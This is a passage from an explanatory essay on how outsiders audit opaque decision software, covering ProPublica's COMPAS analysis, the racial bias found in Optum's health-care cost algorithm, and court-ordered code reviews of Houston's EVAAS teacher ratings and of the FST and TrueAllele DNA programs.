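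ProPublica's reporters chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the sheriff's office released the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and the reporters kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They found errors in 3.75 per cent of a random sample of 400 cases. They counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, leaving out minor matters such as traffic tickets.

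For 7,214 people the reporters had two full years of records. They treated a medium or high score as a flag and got these results for black and white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |

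Of the 1,795 black defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged 805, a false positive rate of 45 per cent. The rate for white defendants was 23 per cent. Among defendants who were arrested again, COMPAS had failed to flag 48 per cent of white defendants and 28 per cent of black defendants.

Across all 7,214 people, COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time. Someone who predicted that nobody would be arrested again would have been right 55 per cent of the time.

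Outcome data was enough for the reporters to do all this without the formula or the ability to run COMPAS on invented defendants. Two months later, the Wisconsin justices cited the findings when explaining their concerns about race.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that left too many reoffenders in the two-year data. The error makes reoffending look more common than it was, but it should hardly affect the false positive rate, which counts only people with no new arrest. A more basic problem is that the data record arrests, not crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the table makes COMPAS's flags look more accurate for black defendants than they were.

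### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe rejected the charge of bias. It judged fairness by whether a score meant the same thing for both races, and by this measure COMPAS did reasonably well. Police later arrested 63 per cent of the black defendants it had flagged and 59 per cent of the white ones. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by researchers with no ties to the company, also concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and hadn't shown that COMPAS was biased.

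The two measures conflict when one group reoffends more often than the other. Suppose a score rates 100 defendants in each of two towns. In Easton, 50 defendants will reoffend, and the score flags 50 people, 30 of whom do. In Weston, 20 will reoffend, and the score flags 20 people, 12 of whom do. A flag means the same in both towns, since 60 per cent of flagged people reoffend in each. The score also flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each town.

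But in Easton the 20 wrong flags fall on the 50 people who would have stayed out of trouble, so the false positive rate is 40 per cent. In Weston, 8 wrong flags fall on 80 such people, which is only 10 per cent. The general relationship is:

false positive rate = (reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders) × (wrong flags ÷ right flags) × share of reoffenders caught

The second and third terms are the same in both towns, at 2/3 and 0.6. The first is 1 in Easton and 0.25 in Weston, so the false positive rates have to differ. To raise Weston's rate to 40 per cent, the score would have to flag another 24 harmless people. Only 12 of the 44 people it flagged would then reoffend, so a flag would be a much less reliable sign of reoffending in Weston than in Easton. Changing the share of reoffenders caught could also make the false positive rates equal, but the score would then miss reoffenders more often in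 one town than in the other. Only a score that never flagged anyone wrongly could avoid all these differences.

In ProPublica's data, police rearrested 51 per cent of the black defendants and 39 per cent of the white ones. Because these rates differ, ProPublica and Northpointe could both have their arithmetic right, and publishing the formula wouldn't have settled the argument. A judge needs to know how likely a defendant who scores 8 is to reoffend, while a defendant who wouldn't have reoffended has more reason to care how often COMPAS labels such defendants high risk.

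Northpointe's measure shows a difference between men and women, though. ProPublica estimated that 61 per cent of men with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 48 per cent of women, so a high score did not mean the same thing for both sexes. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it. The Wisconsin justices had discussed how COMPAS treated gender in their opinion, and records of what happened to people in Florida were more informative on that question than anything the lawyers could tell them.

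### Matching COMPAS with two facts

Researchers also examined how much the formula improved predictions. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, used ProPublica's data to build a simple model from a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. They also recruited 400 people online, gave each one short descriptions of 50 defendants, and asked who would reoffend. The participants were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS.

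In her opinion in Loomis's case, Abrahamson had already cited a 2014 study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) worked as well as COMPAS.

equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that the two-fact model had probably been fitted and tested on the same data, which would exaggerate its accuracy. This isn't much of a danger with two facts and thousands of people. The company also argued that equal accuracy confirmed the quality of COMPAS. That may be so, but it is an odd defence of a product that counties pay for.

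The comparison with people holds up less well. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and got much the same result. But Dressel and Farid had told participants after each guess whether they were right, which judges seldom learn. When Lin and colleagues asked about violent crime, which only 11 per cent of the defendants went on to commit, COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time. Participants were right 83 per cent of the time with feedback and 60 per cent without it. Predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime would have been about as accurate as COMPAS and more accurate than the participants. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested the new results.

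equivant had another complaint, that Dressel and Farid were wrong to describe COMPAS as using 137 inputs. It said the risk assessment used six and that most of the questions concerned needs. Other researchers later counted up to 26 questions behind the violence score, which the company's documents group into a few categories. Outsiders who can't see the formula have trouble even agreeing on how many things go into it.

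### Reconstructing part of the formula

*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) is the most ambitious attempt to recover the formula. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives an equation for the violence score. It subtracts the person's age and age at first arrest, each multiplied by a weight, and adds weighted scores for past violence, past breaches of supervision, and problems with education and work. The guide shows each weight only as the letter *w*, without its value. But if the equation is correct, each extra year of age should lower the score by the same amount.

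To check this, Rudin and colleagues looked for people whose scores depended almost entirely on age. Someone with no criminal record before their first arrest should have about the lowest possible score for their age. They plotted everyone's raw score against age and traced the bottom edge of the cloud of points. The edge should have been a straight line, but it curved. In the 2018 version of the paper, they estimated that each extra year of age lowered the general score by about 0.056 points before age 33 but only 0.021 after 50.

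ProPublica's reporters had calculated that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score, after allowing for age, sex, criminal record and later arrests. Rudin and colleagues objected that the reporters had assumed the wrong relationship between age and the score. When Rudin's team subtracted its own estimate of the age effect, it found that the scores needn't depend on race except through age and criminal history.

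Rudin and colleagues can't be sure of this, because they had none of the answers to the 12 questions about work and education or the 10 about drug use, and only the company could confirm their reconstruction. Even if they are right, the false positive rates still hold, because ProPublica calculated them without assuming anything about age. Rudin and colleagues also found that a model using age alone was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

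The company replied that the equation was a "clearly informal description" and that the guide wasn't the place to discuss how it transformed the variables. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) took this as a sign that they had been right about age, and asked how anyone was supposed to know that a printed equation was informal. They also pointed out that they could find ProPublica's mistake only because ProPublica had published its data and code.

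The company added that every agency using COMPAS already had full access to its variables and scoring. Defendants did not have that access, but if Wisconsin's corrections department did, the state's lawyers could have asked it how COMPAS handled gender.

### Whether a simple published rule would be better

Rudin and colleagues wrote that "COMPAS is a black box because it is proprietary." People could understand the formula, which the company had described as logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with a small number of transformed inputs. Rudin and colleagues concluded that courts should instead use simple published models, since these predict reoffending about as well and anyone can check them for mistakes.

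One such model predicts a new arrest only for men aged 19 or 20, anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. Rudin and colleagues didn't recommend this rule, but they were able to criticise it because they could read all of it.

Rudin and colleagues accepted that trade secrets can encourage companies to invest, but replied that academics will build risk models for free. In comments on their paper, Greg Ridgeway noted that COMPAS also assesses people's needs, and that a probation officer can't use a rule based on age and arrests to identify who needs drug treatment. Shawn Bushway worried that a score based on someone's record doesn't reflect later changes, such as completing a re-entry programme. Rudin and colleagues would leave such things to the judge. This is reasonable, and it strengthens their case against secrecy, because a judge can't sensibly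 adjust a score without knowing what it already includes.

Extra information can also improve predictions. Using data from a different risk assessment, Lin and colleagues found that their statistical model ranked people by risk more accurately when they gave it fifteen facts about each person instead of five. But a company can publish a formula with fifteen inputs just as easily.

A simple rule may also be less useful to the person being assessed than Rudin suggests. A 20-year-old man would see at once why the rule had flagged him, but he would have nothing to correct unless the court had his age wrong. He could only argue that the rule was unfair, and a judge would have to be willing to hear that argument.

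### The wrong answer in Glenn Rodríguez's file

In 2016, a New York State parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner at Eastern Correctional Facility with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, after COMPAS gave him a high score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler told his story in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017). Rodríguez discovered that the employee who filled in his questionnaire had ticked "yes" on one question where the answer should have been "no". Prison staff admitted the mistake, according to *Transparency and Fairness in Algorithms and Criminal Justice* (2020), a presentation to New Mexico legislators.

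Rodríguez still didn't know whether the mistake he had found mattered, because that depended on weights he couldn't see. In the lender's formula from earlier, a missed payment recorded by mistake takes 2 points off an applicant's score under one set of weights and half a point under the other.

After many years in prison, Rodríguez knew men with similar backgrounds who were willing to show him their COMPAS results. One matched him on everything except question 19. This was roughly Ashby's method of changing an input and watching the output, except that Rodríguez used another prisoner's results instead of taking a second test. The comparison gave him good reason to think that his answer to that question had made a large difference to his score. But to draw the same conclusion, a parole board would have had to accept that the two men matched on every other factor COMPAS counted, and neither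 the board nor Rodríguez knew all of those factors.

In 2017 he returned to the parole board with the same faulty score. Wexler writes in another article, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that he could not explain the error's effect without the weights. He persuaded the board to release him that year in spite of the score, which nobody had corrected.

Rodríguez checked his answers, found a mistake and got the prison to admit it, but his score didn't change. The Wisconsin justices had assumed that a defendant who could check his answers could challenge his score. Rodríguez needed access to his inputs to find the mistake, but that access wasn't enough to get the score changed.

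Someone could have shown him the effect of the mistake without revealing the formula, by entering the right answer and running the program again. He would have needed the weights only to argue that COMPAS shouldn't count question 19 so heavily even when the answer was correct.

### COMPAS today

*Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) reports that hundreds of American jurisdictions use COMPAS and that its weights are still secret. The New Mexico jail in the study uses COMPAS within 72 hours of admission to help decide how closely to guard people. Staff can overrule it for any of 14 approved reasons, and did so in about 5 per cent of cases. Like ProPublica, Severson had to test the scores by comparing them with what people did later, in this case using disciplinary records from 40,170 jail stays.

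Rules vary by state. The limits set in Loomis's case bind only Wisconsin's courts, and Kentucky already required judges to consider a risk assessment at sentencing when that ruling came. A 2019 Idaho law opens the records behind pretrial risk tools to the public and entitles defendants to see the calculations and data behind their own scores. It wouldn't have covered someone in Rodríguez's position, because it applies to release before trial and he was asking for parole.

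## An American health-care algorithm: what outcome data revealed

Outsiders rarely get to check the software that hospitals use to rank patients, because medical records are private, unlike the Florida arrest records that let ProPublica test COMPAS. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues were able to check one such program, which hospitals across the United States use to choose patients for extra care. They reported in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Science, 2019) that it favoured white patients over sicker Black patients. The software had no information about race, and it accurately predicted what its maker had built it to predict.

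### How the software chose patients

The software is part of Impact Pro, which hospitals buy from Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. Ziad Obermeyer, the physician who led the study, said in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias* that the company estimates the software screens 70 million people a year.

Hospitals use the scores to choose patients for high-risk care management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra doctors' appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals try to give them to the patients with the greatest needs, assuming that these patients will benefit most.

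The hospital in the study ran the software three times a year. It automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those between the 55th and 97th percentiles to their own doctors, who decided whether the programme would help them. It didn't consider patients below the 55th percentile.

### What the researchers had

The researchers got their data through the hospital, and had no contact with Optum until they had finished. The data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. For each patient they had:

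- the inputs, which were the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and detailed costs
- the score
- the label, which was the patient's total medical spending in the following year
- outcome data, including what the patient's care went on to cost, later diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results

The hospital also had a record of each patient's race, which Optum had deliberately kept out of the software. The researchers couldn't have compared Black and white patients without that record. They didn't need the source code or the weights for any of their comparisons.

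### Right about cost and wrong about illness

Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so a simple comparison did not show the software to be worse at predicting costs for Black patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, Black patients cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059.

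At the 97th percentile, where the hospital put people forward automatically, the researchers found that Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26 per cent more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had worse diabetes, higher blood pressure and more severe anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

Both findings can be true because the hospital's Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist appointments but more emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers suggest reasons including transport, child care, distrust of doctors and doctors' prejudices. A model that predicted these costs correctly would therefore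 give Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients.

*Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) uses the case to argue that explaining a model isn't enough without explaining the society that produced its data. This seems right. A patient given a perfect account of the calculation would learn that her score was low because little had been spent on her care, but not why so little had been spent.

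### Changing the label

The study's best-known figures come from a simulation. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those above the automatic cut-off. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5 per cent. The simulation relied on knowing how ill patients turned out to be, which hospitals don't know when they select patients. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mistakenly describes the increase as the result of training the software to predict illness.

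A separate experiment gives a better idea of what a hospital could achieve. The researchers trained three models on the same kind of data, each with a different label. One label, avoidable costs, covers the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest, and what share of those patients were Black.

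| Label | All costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients chosen. The change would also have made little difference to a hospital that mainly wanted to save money. Care management programmes save money by preventing emergencies, and the patients chosen by predicted illness accounted for almost as much avoidable cost as those chosen by predicted total cost.

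Even with a better label, the hospital has the same number of places. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) objects to treating such limits as fixed, since an organisation could spend some of its model budget on helping more people.

### Two patients with the same illnesses

An invented example shows why the usual checks would have missed the problem. Carol is white and Denise is Black. Both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and heart failure. Carol sees several specialists, and her care cost $11,250 last year. Denise has trouble getting time off work and sees a doctor less often, so hers cost $9,000. Their clinic's software uses this formula:

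score = 0.8 × last year's costs + 500 × number of chronic conditions

Carol scores 9,000 + 2,000 = 11,000. Denise scores 7,200 + 2,000 = 9,200. The clinic offers a nurse to everyone who scores at least 10,000, so Carol gets one and Denise doesn't.

Someone who read the code would find no mention of race. They would see that sicker patients score higher, as they should, and that past costs also count, which looks reasonable because sick people need expensive care. Query access wouldn't help much either. An auditor couldn't resubmit Denise's record with her race changed to white, because the software has no field for race. The software would easily pass the gender test that Kroll and colleagues proposed if that test were adapted to race.

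Checking the predictions would be even more reassuring. Suppose Carol's care costs $11,100 the next year and Denise's costs $9,100. The software was wrong by only $100 in each case.

Now suppose the auditor knows that the score forecasts spending and can see both women's medical records. Both women have the same four illnesses, and all four got worse during the year. The auditor can see that the clinic ranked the women by the care they were likely to receive, when it meant to rank them by the care they needed. One pair of patients could be a coincidence, so she would need thousands more to show a pattern.

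An outsider could have learned only the label, meaning what the algorithm was trained to predict, from good documentation, and Optum's label was already public. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used products of this kind, including Optum's, by how well they predicted costs. Researchers had also known for at least two decades that less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Anyone who put these facts together could have suspected the bias, but measuring it required patient records.

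Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, which Obermeyer helped to write, argues that regulators don't need to open the black box because they can compare a program's scores with the outcome that matters. That comparison is enough to find a bias, but the Science paper warns that researchers can only guess at the cause if they don't know what the program was trained to predict, known as its label. Obermeyer's team knew what to change because they knew the label.

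### The same mistake elsewhere

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, use the term label choice bias for this problem, in which developers want to predict one thing, such as a patient's needs, but train the model on a distorted substitute. They found that it was the most common cause of bias in the health-care algorithms they examined. For example, some hospitals predict who will miss an appointment so that they can schedule around people who don't bother to come, but the records don't distinguish these people from patients who had no way of getting there.

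Even a diagnosis can be a poor label for illness. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) tested a model that predicted whether a doctor had diagnosed someone with diabetes. The model underestimated the risk of actually having diabetes for every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, since people who see doctors less often are less likely to be diagnosed. The count of chronic conditions in the Science paper has the same weakness, as its authors later acknowledged. The gap in illness was therefore probably larger than it appeared.

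Adding information to a model trained on the wrong label can make it worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) illustrates this with two people who have the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. The person in that neighbourhood has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there, but is also more likely to be arrested again. If a model is trained on arrests, the outcome that ProPublica used to test COMPAS, adding the neighbourhood will therefore raise the score of the person less likely to offend.

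They prove a more general rule for models in which the extra fact has a linear effect. Among people who are alike in every other respect the model considers, the extra fact may make the label more likely but the real outcome less likely, or the reverse. In either case, the model will predict the real outcome better without that fact.

They then tried this on synthetic patient data that Obermeyer's team had released, training two models to predict cost. One used 150 facts about each patient, and the other used the 128 that remained after they removed past costs and demographic details. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and selected more Black patients, however many places the programme had.

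### Optum's response

After finishing the study, the researchers contacted Optum, which repeated their analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Optum evidently already had the records needed for this test when the researchers contacted it.

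The company was less accommodating in public. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that it called the researchers' conclusions "misleading" and said hospitals were supposed to combine the cost model with other information, especially the doctor's knowledge of the patient. The company also thanked the researchers for confirming that the model predicted cost very well.

The study had already tested how much the doctors helped. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme. Choosing at random among people with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same groups would have given 26.9 per cent. Doctors also never saw anyone whose score was below the 55th percentile. Narayanan, writing about decision-making software in general, describes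 companies that promise full automation but, when errors arise, point to fine print requiring a human to decide.

Still, Optum was right that hospitals used the scores differently. Awesome Capital's *Population health tools may exacerbate health disparities* (2019) describes how Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, mapped its high-scoring patients and found many of them in wealthy neighbourhoods. This made its staff uncomfortable, so they started looking at chronic conditions and missed appointments as well. Only about 15 per cent of candidates for its programme then qualified on the score alone. In 2019 Partners switched to a tool that considered only chronic conditions. Christine Vogeli, who co-wrote the study, worked at Partners.

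How much harm the software did is also uncertain, because the study didn't measure it. Brian Powers, another author, told HMP Global Learning Network that there was moderate-quality evidence that these programmes improve patients' health, so leaving people out probably had real consequences.

### What regulators did

On the day the study appeared in print, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports that they told the company either to show that the software didn't discriminate or to stop using it. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports that they called the results "unlawful in New York". It was sensible to make the company responsible for producing the evidence, because outsiders would have had to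 get it from hospitals.

Seven years later, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* used the software as its example of a system that was lawful but wrong, and stated that it had broken no regulator's rules. The New York letter contradicts this, though it was only an accusation.

More recent scrutiny of UnitedHealth has concerned a different kind of software. In October 2025, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked its insurance business, UnitedHealthcare, about machine-generated recommendations in decisions on whether to cover patients' care (*Letter from Ranking Member Blumenthal to UHC*). He was concerned that people handling these decisions may have been pressured to follow the recommendations. If they were, the assurance that a person makes the final decision would mean little there too.

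### How often outsiders get such records

The Science paper calls its data a "rare opportunity", and Obermeyer later told the Commonwealth Fund that auditing algorithms was still very hard because the data were difficult to get. Every hospital that uses such software has the scores and its patients' medical records, so it could run the same comparison or let researchers do it, but an outsider can't demand the records. Privacy law prevented Obermeyer's team from publishing the real records, so it released synthetic ones.

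Public data and companies' own tests can partly substitute for outside access. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) used a public national survey to train models that predicted high spending, and found a similar bias. This supports the general finding but can't show what any particular company's product does. Milliman (2020) applied the Science paper's definition of bias to two of its own models and reported no sign of it. That result is useful, but it would be more convincing from someone who didn't sell the models.

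Obermeyer has co-founded two organisations to make access easier. Nightingale Open Science, a nonprofit, works with health systems to give researchers data. Dandelion, a company, planned to test algorithms on its own data for free, but only if developers volunteered them.

None of this would give a patient like Denise much to appeal. She never applied for anything, so her clinic never refused her, and she may not know that the software exists. Even if she read the study, she would learn only that Black patients as a group had lost places, not whether she would have got one.

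## Software examined under court order: teacher ratings and DNA matching

Someone facing prison or dismissal can ask a judge to order disclosure, whereas a patient denied a nurse because of a score may never hear about the score. In American lawsuits over software that rates teachers and software that matches DNA, experts have examined code that its owners treat as a trade secret. Their reviews test in practice Kroll and colleagues' doubts about the value of reading code.

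### How experts read secret code

Before an expert sees the code, the lawyers usually negotiate a protective order, in which a judge lets certain people see confidential material and threatens to punish them if they leak it. *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a ruling by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, describes in detail one such negotiation over TrueAllele, a program that compares DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's.

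Cybergenetics, the Pittsburgh company that makes TrueAllele, offered to let the defence's expert read the code at a time and place the company chose, while an employee watched and a camera recorded. The expert couldn't bring a phone or connect storage devices to the computer, could take notes only by hand, and had to give the notes to the company afterwards. Any breach would carry an automatic $1 million penalty. The company later agreed to let the expert keep the notes, but still required them to be handwritten.

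The defence's expert was Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who had reviewed other DNA programs. He objected that these terms prevented him from compiling or running the code, or emailing the biologists and statisticians he would need to consult. Running the code matters because a line that looks correct may still give a wrong result on an unusual sample. An expert who can pause the program after each step can see where that happens.

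The defence proposed that Adams use whatever software he needed on an isolated computer and copy relevant lines into a sealed report. Under the proposal, nobody with a commercial interest in a competing product could see the code. Companies already accept similar terms when they sue each other. For example, a model order for patent cases in Northern California lets experts print parts of the code and doesn't impose an automatic fine.

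### The trade-secret argument

Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that the code would be valuable to them. He also thought defendants didn't need the code, because they could run TrueAllele online, read its published method, and question him about its validation studies, which test the program on DNA samples.

Rebecca Wexler, who told Glenn Rodríguez's story, thinks the trade-secret privilege has no place in criminal cases. *Procuring Algorithmic Transparency* (Rowe and Prior, 2022) quotes her view that owners of trade secrets "should wield no special power to block criminal defendants' access to evidence". The New Jersey judges agreed with much of this. They wrote that trade-secret law protects a company from its competitors and was never meant to hide relevant information from a defendant.

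Katyal (2019), in *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy*, blames intellectual property law more broadly. Patents and copyright are meant to encourage people to share their work, while trade-secret law protects work only if it is kept hidden. Software companies can use all three for the same product. Because the limits of patents and copyright for software keep shifting, secrecy is their safest choice. TrueAllele fits this account because Cybergenetics has patented the program but left the source code out of the patent documents. Katyal's remedies include "controlled disclosure" in lawsuits and better government contracts.

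Rowe and Prior would rather settle the matter when a government buys the software. They describe the case of Michael Williams, whom Chicago prosecutors charged with murder partly on the evidence of ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunshots with microphones. Its algorithm had classified the sound as a firecracker with 98 per cent confidence. One employee reclassified it as a gunshot, and another later moved the location about a mile, to a place where a camera had filmed Williams's car. When his lawyers challenged the evidence and asked for the company's operating procedures, prosecutors withdrew the evidence and eventually dropped the charges. Williams had spent eleven months in jail by then.

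A contract that entitled defence lawyers to these records might have freed him sooner. But the city would have had to bargain for records that could weaken its own cases, on behalf of people its police arrest. Rowe and Prior answer that police would rather negotiate disclosure than lose evidence at trial.

### Houston's teacher ratings

In 2011 the Houston school district began rating teachers partly with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), which it licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared how much a teacher's students improved on tests with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. The district sorted the resulting scores into five ratings and counted teachers who scored below −2 as ineffective.

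Suppose two teachers' classes each improve by 3 points less than average. One teacher has a smaller class, so her standard error is 1.6 and her score is about −1.9. The other has a standard error of 1.4 and scores about −2.1. Only the second teacher is rated ineffective, although both classes fell behind by the same amount.

Stephen Smith, the federal magistrate judge who heard a lawsuit by the teachers' union and nine teachers, found in *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) that low value-added scores had serious consequences. In 2012 the district had made them a reason not to renew a teacher's contract. It wanted to keep no more than 15 per cent of its ineffective teachers and judged principals partly on progress towards this goal. Between 20 and 26 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective left in each of the three school years from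 2011 to 2014. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the district also rated Daniel Santos, an award-winning sixth-grade teacher, ineffective.

SAS wouldn't show its code or algorithms to the teachers or even to the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' expert, the economist Jesse Rothstein, got far more access to the code than any teacher had, but he couldn't reproduce the scores. Smith didn't list what Rothstein had seen, but he accepted Rothstein's testimony that nobody could verify a score independently without SAS's equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions.

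The code wouldn't have been enough anyway, because each score depended on other teachers' results. In a much simpler version of the calculation, three teachers' students improve by 4, 6 and 8 points, so the average is 6 and the teachers score −2, 0 and +2. If the 8 should have been a 5, correcting it lowers the average to 5, and the scores become −1, +1 and 0. The first two teachers' scores change even though their own records were correct.

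The district told teachers that it couldn't recalculate one person's score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change other teachers' scores. Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility". He concluded that a teacher couldn't check her own score without the data behind all the others, but teachers could see only limited records of students at their own schools.

In May 2017 Smith let the teachers' main claim go to trial. They argued that the district had denied them due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures before the government takes away something like a contracted job. Smith relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples had been destroyed. An appeals court ruled that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves. In Smith's view, a district that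 couldn't offer teachers a comparable check should abandon the policy, and SAS would not have to reveal its secrets.

The district argued that the score was only one factor in a dismissal. A similar argument had helped defeat Loomis's challenge to COMPAS, but Smith didn't believe a hearing officer would ignore a score the district used to identify ineffective teachers.

The teachers lost their other claims, including that EVAAS was too unreliable to be a rational way of judging them. One of their own experts had agreed that the scores correlated with effectiveness, if effectiveness meant improving test results. Smith wrote that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". On the due process claim, he considered only whether SAS had followed its own method and used the right data. A teacher could therefore have the right to check her score and still lose her job because of a poor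 measure of teaching.

The district had stopped using EVAAS in 2016 but was still considering it for future use. It settled the case in October 2017 and agreed not to use the method, as American School & University reported in *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement effectively ended value-added dismissals in Houston, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standards. Education Week (2017) reported more than a dozen similar union lawsuits around the country.

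The Houston teachers needed only to show that they couldn't check their scores for mistakes, and they got this result without identifying any.

### The undocumented step in New York's DNA software

Forensic laboratories compare DNA at a set of standard locations. At each location a person has up to two variants, called alleles, one from each parent. If a swab from a gun contains three alleles at one location, it holds DNA from at least two people. Analysts often can't tell whose DNA is there, because people can share alleles and a very small sample may be missing some alleles or contain stray ones from contamination.

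New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner built the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret such mixtures. FST estimated the probability of the laboratory's results if the suspect had contributed to the mixture, and their probability if an unrelated person had contributed instead. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the results are a thousand times more likely if the suspect contributed than if an unrelated person did. It doesn't mean the odds that the suspect contributed are a thousand to one, because those also depend on the other evidence.

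Prosecutors used FST in thousands of cases. The laboratory tried to block a subpoena for the code, but a federal judge ruled against it. Adams examined the code for the defence and found a step that the laboratory had not described in its published account of FST. When the alleles at a location in a DNA mixture together made up more than 97 per cent of those in a population, the program left that location out of its calculation without telling the user.

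Suppose the likelihood ratios at three locations are 20, 10 and 0.5. The program multiplies them to get 100. If it leaves out the third location, which favours the suspect, the result is 200 and the evidence against him looks twice as strong. But if the third ratio had been 2, leaving it out would have helped him by reducing the result from 400 to 200.

Two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, told the New Jersey judges that the step tended to overestimate guilt. The laboratory replied that the step barely affected the results. The laboratory's claim is plausible for many samples. If a mixture contains nearly all the common alleles at a location, almost anybody could have contributed to it, so the ratio there will often be close to 1. But defendants couldn't check the claim in their own cases, because they didn't know the step existed.

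The discovery also weakened the evidence that FST worked. The laboratory may have added the step after a validation study, in which case the study tested a different program from the one prosecutors used. Kroll and colleagues had warned about a similar problem with voting machines.

ProPublica, which had investigated COMPAS, persuaded the judge to lift the protective order and published the code in October 2017. The laboratory had already decided by then to phase out FST. Critics credit the code review for that decision, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

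The criticism helped at least one defendant, whose lawyers cited the errors in the source code. In 2022 a New Jersey appeals court reversed his convictions and ordered a new trial because prosecutors hadn't shown that scientists generally accepted FST, according to a case summary by Midpage.

### TrueAllele and *State v. Pickett*

In April 2017 police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby. Analysts using ordinary DNA methods linked Pickett to a ski mask found along his route, but they couldn't interpret the samples from the guns. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, which used its TrueAllele software to link him to a revolver as well.

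Pickett's lawyers asked for the code to challenge the program before trial. Perlin replied that TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines, and that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years of full-time work to finish. The company had offered supervised visits with pen and paper, but the appeals judges cited Perlin's estimate as a reason why such visits wouldn't be enough.

In February 2021 the judges ordered the prosecution to produce the code, along with test records, bug reports and a history of changes, under a suitable protective order. They did not find the 36 validation studies persuasive. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had helped write six of those and advised on the seventh. None of the studies had examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. One group supporting Pickett pointed out that the version used in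 his case was newer than all the studies.

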